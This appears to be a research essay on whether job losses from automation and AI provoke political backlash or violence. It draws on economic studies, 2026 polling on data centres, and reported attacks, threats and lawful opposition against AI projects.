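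In *We Were The Robots* (2019), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig estimated which occupation each person would probably have had in the labour market before automation. They then measured each person's exposure to automation by combining how easily machines could do that work with how fast the country was installing robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after adjusting for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and the effects of globalisation. They were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics.

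People with those attitudes might also turn to violence, which neither study measured. Ponticelli and Voth's counts of unrest give a rough indication. From 1994 to 2008, as robots spread through European factories, the average country had 0.7 incidents a year, compared with 1.8 between the two world wars. Robots evidently did not bring general disorder to Europe, although many other things had changed since the interwar years, and a few attacks on machines would barely affect these counts.

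Other losses in rich countries had similar effects. Thiemo Fetzer (2019) found that support for the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union, rose more among people and places that lost more from welfare cuts after 2010. Some people also harmed themselves. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott (2020) found that American counties more exposed to Chinese competition had more deaths from drug overdoses.

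A party that wins office with the votes of displaced workers can pass laws that seize assets or weaken judges, and it will have the support of the police. Counts of riots would not include this expropriation by the state.

Similar losses might also help different parties in the future. Stanig told PsyPost that he and his colleagues suspect the decline of trade unions partly explains the turn to the right, though they had yet to test this. The robots in these studies mostly replaced factory workers, whereas generative AI threatens the jobs of clerks and programmers, who have different political habits. The study period ended before such systems existed, so the evidence that people who lose out respond by voting is stronger than the evidence about which parties they will support.

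### When payments calm and when they provoke

In 2006 India began to guarantee rural households up to 100 days of paid work a year at the minimum wage. The programme started in poorer districts and reached the rest of rural India by 2008. Fetzer (2020) compared violence before and after it arrived. Before the programme, a poor monsoon, which cuts farm incomes, led to more fighting between Maoist insurgents and the state. Afterwards, that link largely disappeared. Some income in the years when the harvest failed was enough, even if people did not become much richer, much as Scott's account of peasant rebellion would lead one to expect.

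Aditya Dasgupta, Kishore Gawande and Devesh Kapur (2017) found that India's rural employment guarantee led to large long-run reductions in Maoist violence, but overwhelmingly in districts where the administration was already able to run the programme. Gaurav Khanna and Laura Zimmermann (2017) found that violence rose at first, mainly because the police attacked insurgents more often. They suggest that villagers who expected to benefit from the programme gave the police more information.

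Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston found that two programmes in the Philippines had opposite effects. One gave cash to poor families who kept their children in school and took them for health checks. A government experiment randomly chose which of 130 villages would get the programme first. Those villages had substantially fewer conflict incidents than the others, and insurgents lost influence there.

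The other programme paid for roads, schools and other projects that villagers helped to choose. Only municipalities below a poverty threshold qualified, so Crost and colleagues could compare places just below it with nearly identical places just above. Casualties rose sharply in the municipalities that narrowly qualified, mostly because of insurgent attacks while officials were still preparing the projects. Insurgents probably attacked because they expected a successful programme to reduce their support. Payments to families give attackers much less to sabotage than a road project, which involves months of public meetings that provide a target and plenty of warning.

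Cash transfers do not always reduce violence either. Premand and Rohner (2024), in *Cash and Conflict*, studied a government programme in Niger that chose the villages to receive transfers at random. The trial covered nearly 4,000 villages over seven years, according to a working-paper version. The transfers did not reduce violence. If anything, they increased conflict events in the short term by 0.63 percentage points, or about six villages in every thousand, largely through terrorist attacks by foreign rebel groups. Because these groups came from outside the country, making local people better off could do little to dissuade them.

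Payments therefore seem to make people less likely to join in violence, but to provoke organised groups that depend on their discontent. Rich countries have few such groups, so the second effect should usually be small there. It could still arise on a modest scale. If an AI company promised a town a school in return for accepting a data centre, for example, militant opponents would have a reason to attack before the school opened and won people over.

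Britto and colleagues used Brazilian records to compare dismissed workers who just qualified for unemployment benefit with others who just missed it. The benefit cancelled the whole rise in ordinary crime that follows a layoff, but the effect vanished as soon as payments stopped. Benefits that run for a few months would thus do little to prevent crime among people whose occupation has gone for good.

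Manasi Deshpande and Michael Mueller-Smith (2022) followed young Americans who lost disability benefits at 18 because of a change in the law. Losing the benefit raised criminal charges against them by 20 per cent over the next two decades. Charges for offences that bring in money, such as theft and fraud, rose by 60 per cent. These results suggest that a payment people receive whether or not they steal can reduce theft, presumably because people who can pay the rent have less need to steal. In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, by contrast, such payments do not reduce theft.

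The promise of future payments may do more to prevent violence than payments already received. Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan (2016) studied a programme in Liberia that gave former fighters farm training and start-up supplies. Participants spent less time on illegal work and showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries in a neighbouring country's war. The reduction was greatest among men whose supplies had not arrived and who expected cash later, because they still had something to lose. This favours a steady AI dividend over a single large payment, as long as people believe the dividend will continue.

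### What carries over to AI

Studies in fairly different places have found that people are more likely to take part in violence when honest work pays less and there is more to seize, and less likely to when they have a reliable income. The size of these effects is harder to generalize because it depends on institutions, which vary widely.

In Mexico, police solved only about 20 per cent of homicides at the height of the drug war, and as few as 4 per cent in the most violent states. Dell and colleagues note that studies in countries with strong institutions have found little connection between job opportunities and violent crime. A dismissed worker in Denmark would be more likely than one in Mexico to receive benefits, less likely to know a criminal recruiter, and more likely to be arrested if he turned to violence. European election results are therefore a better guide than Mexican homicide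 rates to how a country like Denmark would respond, though that would change if AI depleted the budget that pays for police and benefits.

Civil war is also less likely in richer countries. Fearon and Laitin estimated that a country in the poorest tenth by average income had an 18 per cent chance of civil war over a decade, compared with about 1 per cent for one in the richest tenth. Average and typical incomes have mostly risen together, so it is hard to tell which of them reduces the risk. AI could make a country much richer on average while most of its people became poorer, and the data include hardly any countries like that.

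The shocks in these studies were also small compared with those transformative AI could cause. A large loss in the Mexican data was about 5 per cent of non-farm jobs, and multiplying the result by ten would not reliably predict the effect of losing half. Crowds may stay quiet up to some threshold and then riot all at once, as in Granovetter's model. But people who have lost nearly everything may instead become resigned, as most families did in Marienthal.

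Most of these studies compare places that lost more with places that lost less, so they would miss any effect that a nationwide shock had everywhere. If AI added 10 homicides per 100,000 people in every district, and 5 more in the districts with the greatest job losses, a study that compared districts would detect only the extra 5. Unaffected places also soften a local slump, because people can move there for work and taxes collected there can fund aid. Both remedies would be more limited if AI displaced workers everywhere at once.

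However, unlike a coffee slump, which makes a country poorer, AI that replaces workers should make it richer. Colantone told Bocconi University that firms that adopt robots are usually successful, so in principle they produce the money to pay for redistribution. A government hit by transformative AI could then afford much larger transfers than India or the Philippines could, if it was still able to tax the firms that had gained.

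## Surveys and experiments on reactions to AI and automation

In 2026, pollsters asked Americans about AI almost every month. The answers show fairly well what people fear, whom they distrust and what they might accept in return, which matters because governments are more likely to share the gains from AI if voters demand it. The answers are much less useful for predicting violence.

### Who expects to lose

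Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May and found that 65 per cent expected fewer jobs and 18 per cent expected more. In a Bentley University and Gallup survey reported by Semafor, nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs over the next decade.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected job losses in general, but workers did not expect their own jobs to disappear. If most workers still think their own jobs are safe, they have no personal loss to be angry about yet. Being dismissed would also shock them more, which matters if anger depends on relative deprivation.

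Polls differ on whether young people are more worried about AI's effect on jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten people expected AI to cut jobs and that Generation Z was the most pessimistic, but CBS found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect cuts.

Opinions about AI do not closely follow the division between rich and poor used in bargaining models. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of adults saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, including majorities at every income level. Richer and poorer people were also about equally likely to see a high risk of greater inequality, but 66 per cent of Democrats saw that risk, compared with 36 per cent of Republicans. A campaign to tax AI profits might therefore begin as a dispute between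 parties, though that could change once people had lost income.

### Data centres as a target

In March 2026, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area, and 48 per cent strongly opposed one. Only 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear power plant, a figure that has never exceeded 63 per cent since Gallup first asked in 2001. Opposition to data centres did not differ meaningfully by income.

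The level of opposition depends on how the question is worded. Around the time of Gallup's poll, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found only 49 per cent opposed to a local data centre. Its question let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed one, so many of Gallup's opponents may not have felt strongly. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition had reached 61 per cent when Annenberg repeated the question in June and July, so a change of wording cannot explain the rise.

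Majorities of both parties oppose local data centres, though opposition is stronger among Democrats. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in the October ABC poll, 81 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. A survey by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI laboratories, found less opposition. According to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), direct opposition in that survey fell short of a majority, though nearly half of respondents supported a temporary ban on construction.

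Americans may also be unusual in how little they support new AI data centres. The polling company Public First asked people in 15 countries whether they supported building more of them. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Don’t Want New AI Data Centers, Poll Suggests*, 26 per cent of Americans did, compared with about 30 per cent in Britain, France and Germany, 65 per cent in India and 74 per cent in Nigeria.

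Researchers disagree about whether people who oppose data centres object to the buildings or to AI. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute, which argues that American security depends on data centres, ran a randomised experiment comparing them with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but judge a proposed data centre by what they think of the AI industry.

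People's own explanations only partly support this. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 28 per cent raised environmental damage and 13 per cent a broad distrust of AI. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 44 per cent said that job losses from AI or automation would be on their minds. But Verasight had people tick reasons on a list, which is easier than thinking of them unprompted.

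Annenberg's figures fit the Virginia explanation less well. Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points while views of AI stayed the same. Heavy users of AI were less negative about its effect on the country, but 60 per cent of them opposed a local data centre, compared with 64 per cent of non-users. Dislike of AI probably adds to the opposition without explaining why it grew so fast.

Preventing violence depends partly on why people object to data centers. A developer can fix much of the problem if people mainly object to noise and water use, but a better building won't satisfy people who object to AI itself, and stopping construction may only move their anger to another target.

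### What people would accept

The Virginia researchers also asked what payment would change people's minds. In June 2026 they surveyed more than 3,200 adults, of whom 2,642 did not support a local data centre. UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) reports that the median non-supporter would switch for a one-off tax rebate of $10,000, or $50,000 in households earning more than $150,000. Twenty-two per cent of non-supporters would accept only a payment above $1 million.

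Taken literally, a rebate of $10,000 would persuade half of the non-supporters and raise total support to about 59 per cent. The institute estimates that this would cost $240 million in a median-sized county, which implies about 24,000 residents. In Indianapolis, which has almost 900,000 people, the same rebate would cost nearly $9 billion. That is more than four times the price of a $2 billion data centre awaiting a decision there (Reuters, 2026), so payments of this size make sense only where few people live nearby.

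People had nothing at stake when they named these prices, and some may have asked for more than they would really take. A later experiment from the same institute randomly assigned people to four conditions with different kinds of local investment and measured their opinions before and after they heard about them. In WVTF's *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (November 2026), the institute's Maura Austin said that direct payouts did best but still did not bring "average" support, presumably the middle of the scale. She added that quieter buildings and cooling that used less water would probably not be enough either.

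The two results are compatible because a payment can win over many people, yet average support can stay low if the strongest opponents do not change their minds. A developer could win a local vote and still face a determined minority, and sabotage requires very few people.

A rebate for living near a data centre also differs from compensation for losing a career. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. Most said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120 per cent of it. That share was about the same among low, middle and high earners. Only 26 per cent of workers valued their jobs mainly for the pay and benefits.

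Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary after a large AI shock but might not make up for the loss of purpose, companionship and status. However, the question was about leaving a job voluntarily. People whose employers have already replaced them cannot choose to stay, and may gladly take the money. Respondents who thought AI was more likely to automate their jobs did ask for slightly less money to leave.

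People who expected AI to harm their industry were more inclined to believe that the political system is "rigged", and this link was strongest among those who valued their work for more than money. This is only a correlation, and people who already thought the system was rigged may have expected worse from AI. It is still a reason to doubt that governments can resolve every grievance with cash payments.

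In US polls, most respondents want rules on AI as well as money. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* cites Ipsos polls in which support for government action to prevent AI job losses rose from 43 per cent in April 2023 to 72 per cent in January 2026. UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* reports an October poll for CNBC in which 52 per cent of registered voters wanted developers to pause advanced AI until Congress adopted safety rules.

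Safety rules might also make data centres more acceptable. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that opposition to a local data centre fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the proposal came with AI safety guardrails. The institute campaigns on AI policy, so the result needs confirmation from a pollster with less of a stake in it.

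Many Americans do not trust the executives and politicians who would manage the spread of AI. Spotlight PA (2026) cites a survey in which 7 per cent of voters trusted technology executives to make decisions affecting their lives. In the ABC poll, 49 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI, and two thirds, including 54 per cent of Republicans, said that the federal government was doing too little to regulate it. Veilleux-Lepage argues that violence becomes more likely when people think they have no peaceful way to bring about change. If so, this distrust suggests a higher risk of violence, although people who want more federal regulation have presumably not given up on the government.

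### Experiments on the threat of automation

Surveys cannot show whether fear of AI changes the policies people want, because people who fear AI also differ in other ways. For *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang therefore ran three experiments that gave randomly chosen American workers information about automation. She expected that some people blamed immigrants and foreign workers for losses that machines had caused, and that correcting this might change what they wanted from government. The information convinced the workers that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

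Those experiments came before ChatGPT, but newer AI has not clearly changed the result. Anil Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and published the study about two years later. They told some people that AI able to replace workers in many occupations would arrive by 2026, others by 2030 and others by 2060. Only the 2060 group became significantly more worried about losing jobs within ten years, perhaps because the earlier dates seemed unbelievable. Support for policy responses hardly changed in any group.

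In experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States, Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs (2026) led some participants to see AI as replacing human labour. Those participants became less satisfied with democracy and less willing to take part in politics about the technology. This reaction is closer to the resignation of the unemployed in Marienthal than to revolt, but it is still worrying, because a few firms or officials can more easily decide who gets the gains from AI when citizens withdraw from politics.

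These experiments suggest that warnings alone will not produce a mass demand for redistribution. They provide little evidence about what people would do after mass dismissals, because participants only read a paragraph about job losses, which does not use up their savings and which they may forget by the next day. The studies of actual layoffs and benefit cuts are a better guide to how people would respond.

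### Why polls exaggerate support for violence

Pollsters sometimes ask people directly whether violence is justified. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and colleagues (2022) showed why the answers mislead, using four survey experiments with 4,904 Americans. Earlier estimates of support for partisan violence had a median of 18.5 per cent. When Westwood and colleagues described specific acts and separated attentive from inattentive respondents, their median estimate was 2.9 per cent.

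Some people click through surveys at random, which inflates the figures. When almost everybody would honestly answer no, random clicks can produce most of the yes answers, though they hardly affect a question on which opinion is evenly split. The table assumes that 2 per cent of people really support an attack, that attentive people answer honestly and that inattentive people choose yes half the time.

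| Share answering at random | Support that the poll reports |
|---|---|
| None | 2 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 4.4 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 9.2 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 16.4 per cent |

Inattention can also create false differences between groups. If 30 per cent of young respondents and 5 per cent of older ones answer at random, the young will seem almost four times as likely to support violence, even if their views are identical.

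Vague questions are a separate problem because one respondent may take "violence" to mean shoving at a protest while another thinks of murder. Westwood and colleagues also asked what should happen to the attackers, and nearly all respondents wanted them charged. Even under generous assumptions about inattentive respondents, Westwood and colleagues put support for violence at no more than about 7 per cent.

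In the Emerson College poll, 41 per cent of young voters called a specific act, the killing of Brian Thompson, at least somewhat acceptable. Inattention is unlikely to explain the whole figure, because most of the young respondents would have had to answer at random. But some may have said "somewhat acceptable" to express their dislike of health insurers, without wanting anyone else to be killed.

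A poll about attacks on AI companies would be better if it described one act, such as setting fire to a data centre while a guard is inside, instead of asking whether attacks are ever justified. It should also check that people had read the description and ask whether the attacker should go to prison. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) found a limited but notable number of online messages supporting the man accused of attacking the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Such messages cannot show how common the view is, because they come only from people who chose to post.

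### From opinion to action

Public opinion is a poor guide even to lawful action. In Verasight's survey of 1,000 adults, 40 per cent said they would consider signing a petition against a local data centre, 20 per cent said they would consider attending a protest, and 38 per cent said they would do nothing. Caltech researchers found similar support for a state ban on data centres in Texas and Michigan, but 12 Michigan counties had adopted bans, compared with only one in Texas. Differences in local law and organisation, which questions about attitudes do not measure, presumably explain the gap.

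The problem is far worse for violence because so few people commit it. If one American adult in a million were ready to attack an AI company, the country would have about 270 potential attackers. A random poll of 1,000 people would have about one chance in a thousand of including even one of them, and anyone it did include would have a strong reason to lie.

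## What AI has displaced so far, and the opposition it has met

Police and court records, unlike polls, show what opponents of AI have done. The implications of those acts for transformative AI depend partly on how much people had already lost to AI when the acts took place, and in the labour market they had lost fairly little.

### A small shock that falls mostly on the young

American unemployment rose from 3.6 per cent in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 4.4 per cent at the end of 2025. Higher interest rates could explain a rise of that size. The rate reached 10 per cent after the 2008 financial crisis.

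The clearest sign of displacement is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen track employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, a large payroll company. In August 2026 they reported no widespread displacement, but found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. A year earlier, their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* had put the gap at 13 per cent.

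The 19 per cent gap compares young people's employment in the exposed occupations with their employment in other occupations, so it is not the share of exposed jobs that have gone. If their employment in other occupations had grown by 10 per cent, the same gap would mean that employment in the exposed ones had fallen by about 11 per cent.

Critics point out that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and that borrowing became more expensive in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tried to account for this in 2025 by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes anything that affects the whole firm equally. The pattern also held when they left out technology firms. Even so, a firm short of money might stop hiring junior programmers before junior nurses, with or without AI.

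Other researchers have found much less displacement. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab reported in 2025 that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet, and that some of the change had begun before the release. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to their pay records, and found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. These results are compatible with the sharp fall found among some young American workers, because such a small group barely moves the average for everybody.

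Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini studied 285,000 American firms and found that those adopting generative AI reduced their junior staff mainly by hiring fewer people. This affects how young people might respond, because a graduate who never gets an interview has no former colleagues to organise with and no particular employer to blame.

Most American firms still don't use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which the share using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that pace, half would be using AI in a little under five years. It could happen sooner, because new technologies often spread faster once they are familiar. But the survey counts a firm as using AI even if it does so for only one task.

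Labour's share of American income is low, but AI cannot be the main reason. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 53.8 per cent of output in the non-farm business sector, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. The share was above 60 per cent in the early 2000s, and most of the fall came before 2022.

AI has changed wealth more visibly than wages. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025. According to Federal Reserve figures for that year, the richest 1 per cent of American households owned about half of all household shareholdings, while the poorer half owned about 1 per cent. If AI adds $1 trillion to the value of these shareholdings and the gain follows existing ownership, a household in the top 1 per cent gets about $375,000 on average and one in the bottom half gets about $150.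 AI has already reallocated a large amount of wealth without much loss of work, though most of the gain is unrealised and could vanish in a crash.

### Will AI keep spreading slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic effects will take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting those products adopted. Adoption requires people to learn new habits, firms to reorganise, and regulators to decide what to allow, and releasing a better model does not by itself speed these up. They compare AI with electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned the buildings around many small motors.

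The rival view is that AI is starting to accelerate its own development. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and Claude worked under human supervision, so the exact share is uncertain, though the increase is harder to dismiss.

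Faster research alone would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Suppose a medical tool takes one year to invent and another nine for hospitals to test, buy and reorganise around. If AI makes invention ten times as fast, the total falls only from 10 years to 9.1. If AI also halves the other nine years, the total is 4.6. The dispute is therefore about which of the slow steps AI can speed up. AI could plausibly write the software that connects a new tool to a hospital's records, but it cannot make patients recover sooner in a trial or force a legislature to meet. New companies could also skip the reorganisation by using AI from the start, and then take business from firms slow to change.

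Jobs can disappear suddenly even when firms adopt a technology slowly on average. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that almost all the fall in American routine employment since the 1980s occurred around recessions, even though computers improved steadily. Managers may put off a painful reorganisation in good years and carry it out when sales collapse. If AI becomes able to do far more than firms use it for, the next recession could bring several years of displacement at once.

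For now, the evidence on jobs better supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but the evidence on research gives some reason to doubt that this will last. The violence of 2025 and 2026 therefore came amid rising expectations and scattered losses, and we cannot infer from it how people would respond if a city lost half its jobs.

### Attacks and threats

Shortly before one in the morning on 6 April 2026, somebody shot at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note opposing data centres. Five days earlier, a city commission had approved the rezoning of land in Gibson's district for a $500 million project. Fortune (2026) reports that Gibson had supported the rezoning but did not sit on the commission. Police had not arrested anyone when Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, described the case in late October.

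Four days after the shooting, a man firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. According to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), his state charges include attempted murder and carry 19 years to life in prison, and he also faces federal charges. His lawyer blames a mental health crisis and denies that he wanted to hurt anyone. In the latest court step reported by ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), a judge on 8 July set a date for the preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

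In October, McCabe (2026) assessed these attacks for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* examines the record so far and how new terrorist causes have emerged in the past. According to Exame's account, both attacks fit CSIS's definition of terrorism, under which a non-state attacker intends to kill and to advance a political aim by intimidating a wider public. Neither attack killed anyone. McCabe found no link between them and no organisation directing a campaign, but saw some potential for this kind of violence to grow.

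The classification is somewhat uncertain because nobody knows who shot at Gibson's door and no court has ruled on Moreno-Gama's intentions. The conclusion that there is no campaign is firmer, though McCabe would revise it if attackers began to copy one another's methods and targets, or if organised groups openly backed violence.

Threats are far more common than attacks. CNN reviewed more than 100 police reports about data centres from the past year, and about 70 involved alleged threats, intimidation or planned attacks, according to *Veri Merkezleri Üzerine Tehditler Küçük Kasabaları Terk Ediyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of the investigation. In Israel, ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI* adds that CNN counted more than ten bomb threats against construction sites. On 22 April, workers fled an Amazon site in Manassas, Virginia, after finding a note about bombs that did not exist.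 World Journal's *抗議數據中心升溫 全國爆數十起暴力恐嚇* reports CNN's finding that the threats rarely led to violence but took up hundreds of hours of police time.

CNN counted only the reports it obtained, so the true number of threats could be much higher. The count may also include threats that have little to do with AI. For example, people scratched bomb threats into bathroom walls, and if those bathrooms were on building sites closed to the public, workers most likely wrote them. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Shooting threat forces evacuation at Fayetteville data center* describes a written threat at a Georgia data centre for which police gave no motive.

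Threats can change how a town governs itself even if nobody carries them out. The treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned in May 2026 because of threats over a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* reports an Indiana councilwoman's claim that somebody "swatted" her family in December 2025 by making a hoax emergency call that sent armed police to them. Gliha and Freeman found that officials in Tyrone Township, Michigan, received violent messages over a project that did not exist. A builder in California got abusive calls in the middle of the night because people had mistaken his housing estate for a data centre.

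Vandals have also damaged AI-related equipment. According to Exame's account of the CSIS analysis, they had destroyed more than 240 of Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States by early September 2026. Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026) mentions defaced robots and burnt Waymo driverless taxis. People burned several of those taxis in Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests about immigration raids, so damage to a machine is weak evidence of anger about AI.

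The most destructive case was in Nepal and did not concern AI. During the youth uprising of September 2025, demonstrators set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country, according to The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organisation. The causes of the uprising included corruption and unemployment. Data centres can become targets in a general uprising even if nobody blames them for anything in particular.

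For a sense of scale, CSIS counted 750 domestic political attacks and plots in the United States between 1994 and the summer of 2025, according to The Week's *Political violence*, or about 24 a year. In the last ten years of that period, right-wing attackers killed 112 people and left-wing attackers killed 13. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) records 14 deaths, more than that ten-year left-wing total, in the New Orleans ramming attack that an Islamic State supporter carried out on New Year's Day 2025. The US Capitol Police, who protect Congress, investigated 14,938 threats and other worrying communications in 2025.

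| | Opposition to AI or data centres | United States in general |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 2 that CSIS counts as terrorism, both in April 2026 | About 24 attacks and plots a year |
| Deaths | None | 125 in ten years from right-wing and left-wing attacks |
| Threats | About 70 police reports that CNN reviewed | 14,938 cases for Congress alone in 2025 |

The rows are not exactly comparable, but AI was clearly a minor and new source of American political violence up to October 2026. Two attacks within a week could be the start of a trend or a coincidence, and six months without another comparable attack on a person slightly favours coincidence.

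### What the attackers objected to

Moreno-Gama warned in his writings of humanity's "impending extinction", according to court filings described by the Associated Press. A higher basic income or a job guarantee would not address that fear. His lawyer says he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger. The Soufan Center (2026) notes that many organisations worried about AI distanced themselves from the attack and from violence in general.

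People who threaten councillors usually object to something local. In February 2026, police in Illinois arrested a 33-year-old businessman who had suggested on Facebook that people shoot those behind a data centre proposed for Troy. He described himself as a moderate Republican and said that others had taken his words out of context. He complained about electricity bills and water, and felt that the mayor and council were not listening. The project would have brought hundreds of jobs to the area, so it is very unlikely that he was protesting about a lack of jobs.

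California's Imperial Valley had a similar dispute. KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026) describes the arrest of a 22-year-old accused of threatening a developer who wanted to build a 950,000-square-foot data centre beside a residential neighbourhood. Residents feared for their power grid, water and air. These disputes are about who bears the burdens of a building, and local governments had them over power stations and landfills long before AI.

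Job loss comes up more often in online discussion than in criminal cases. In 2025, the Soufan Center found that calls to destroy data centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in hostile posts. In May 2026, it found that commenters also feared AI would concentrate wealth among a few dozen people, and that worries about automation blended into a wider dislike of corporations. The motives are therefore harder to separate than the court cases suggest. Someone who objects to a data centre's water use at a zoning meeting may also be afraid of losing his job, but raise water because the zoning board can act on it.

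An attacker's target is weak evidence of motive because of the accountability gap that Veilleux-Lepage's *Beyond Misuse* describes. Someone angry about losing a job may attack a data centre simply because it is within reach.

Opposition to AI also attracts people who were already committed to other causes. White supremacists in Michigan and Texas have combined slogans against data centres with antisemitic ones, according to Exame's account of the CSIS analysis. Miami Herald (2026) reports that five people faced charges of conspiracy to murder over an alleged plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House in June 2026, and that data centres were among the group's grievances. In the Netherlands, members of the environmental group Extinction Rebellion threw chemicals at a Microsoft data centre in July. The Soufan Center (2026) says that Extinction Rebellion cited electricity use and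 the undemocratic power of the very rich.

This variety of motives, like the mixed economic interests that AI creates, makes a unified movement less likely and a settlement harder to negotiate. It also gives small extremist groups more kinds of people to recruit.

### Moratoria, cancelled projects and elections

Opponents have achieved far more by lawful means than by force. The United States had more than 500 local restrictions on data centres by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*. At least 19 Michigan municipalities adopted moratoria after the dispute over the Saline Township project.

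In September 2025, after months of organised opposition from residents, Google withdrew a proposal for a large data centre on the south-eastern edge of Indianapolis, just before the council was due to vote on it. The attack on Gibson's home seven months later did not reverse the rezoning he had supported. Two cases prove little about which method works, but when the attack happened, people in the city had recently seen ordinary campaigning succeed against Google.

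A research group that tracks these disputes estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed about $64 billion of data centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025. The Miami Herald reports $98 billion for March to June 2025 alone. Both totals include delays as well as cancellations, and most of the first total was delays. A developer may also move a cancelled project to another town. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council unanimously refused in August 2025 to annex land for a data centre, and the developer then pursued the same site under the county's rules.

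Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, went further in April 2026 and passed a referendum that gives them a say over large tax incentives for developers. The city of Imperial has sued over the data centre in its valley, alleging that the project skipped a required review. Woodbury County, Iowa, has gone to court against the town of Salix, which annexed 900 acres of farmland for a site that Google was considering.

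In 2026 Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause construction until 2027 for data centres that need 20 megawatts or more, and legislators in at least 12 other states proposed moratoria. In November 2025 Georgia Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity prices, their first wins in statewide elections for state office since 2006. Power bills and data centres were leading issues in the campaign.

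Kalaycı recounts that many politicians in both parties stopped supporting new data centres before the midterm elections of November 2026, although Donald Trump continued to back them. Talking Points Memo argued afterwards that the backlash had helped Democrats win. That may well be true in places with an unpopular project nearby, but voters were also judging Trump and the economy, so the national result cannot show how many votes data centres changed. Opponents can still see from it that a major party has a reason to court them, which should make violence look less necessary.

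Opposing data centres through local government works less well for people who lose their jobs. A town that refuses a building permit still cannot stop a local insurer from using software that runs in another state. Even if every American town banned data centres, firms could rent computing power abroad and still dismiss clerks. The AI companies' safety pauses in 2026 did not address job losses either.

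Unions have done more to protect jobs. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that prevents studios from requiring them to use AI. Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and their 2025 contract raised pay by about 62 per cent over six years and barred fully automated equipment. Both groups acted while employers still needed them, which is when the bargaining models suggest workers should act. Most customer service staff and junior programmers have no union, and employers can replace them more easily.

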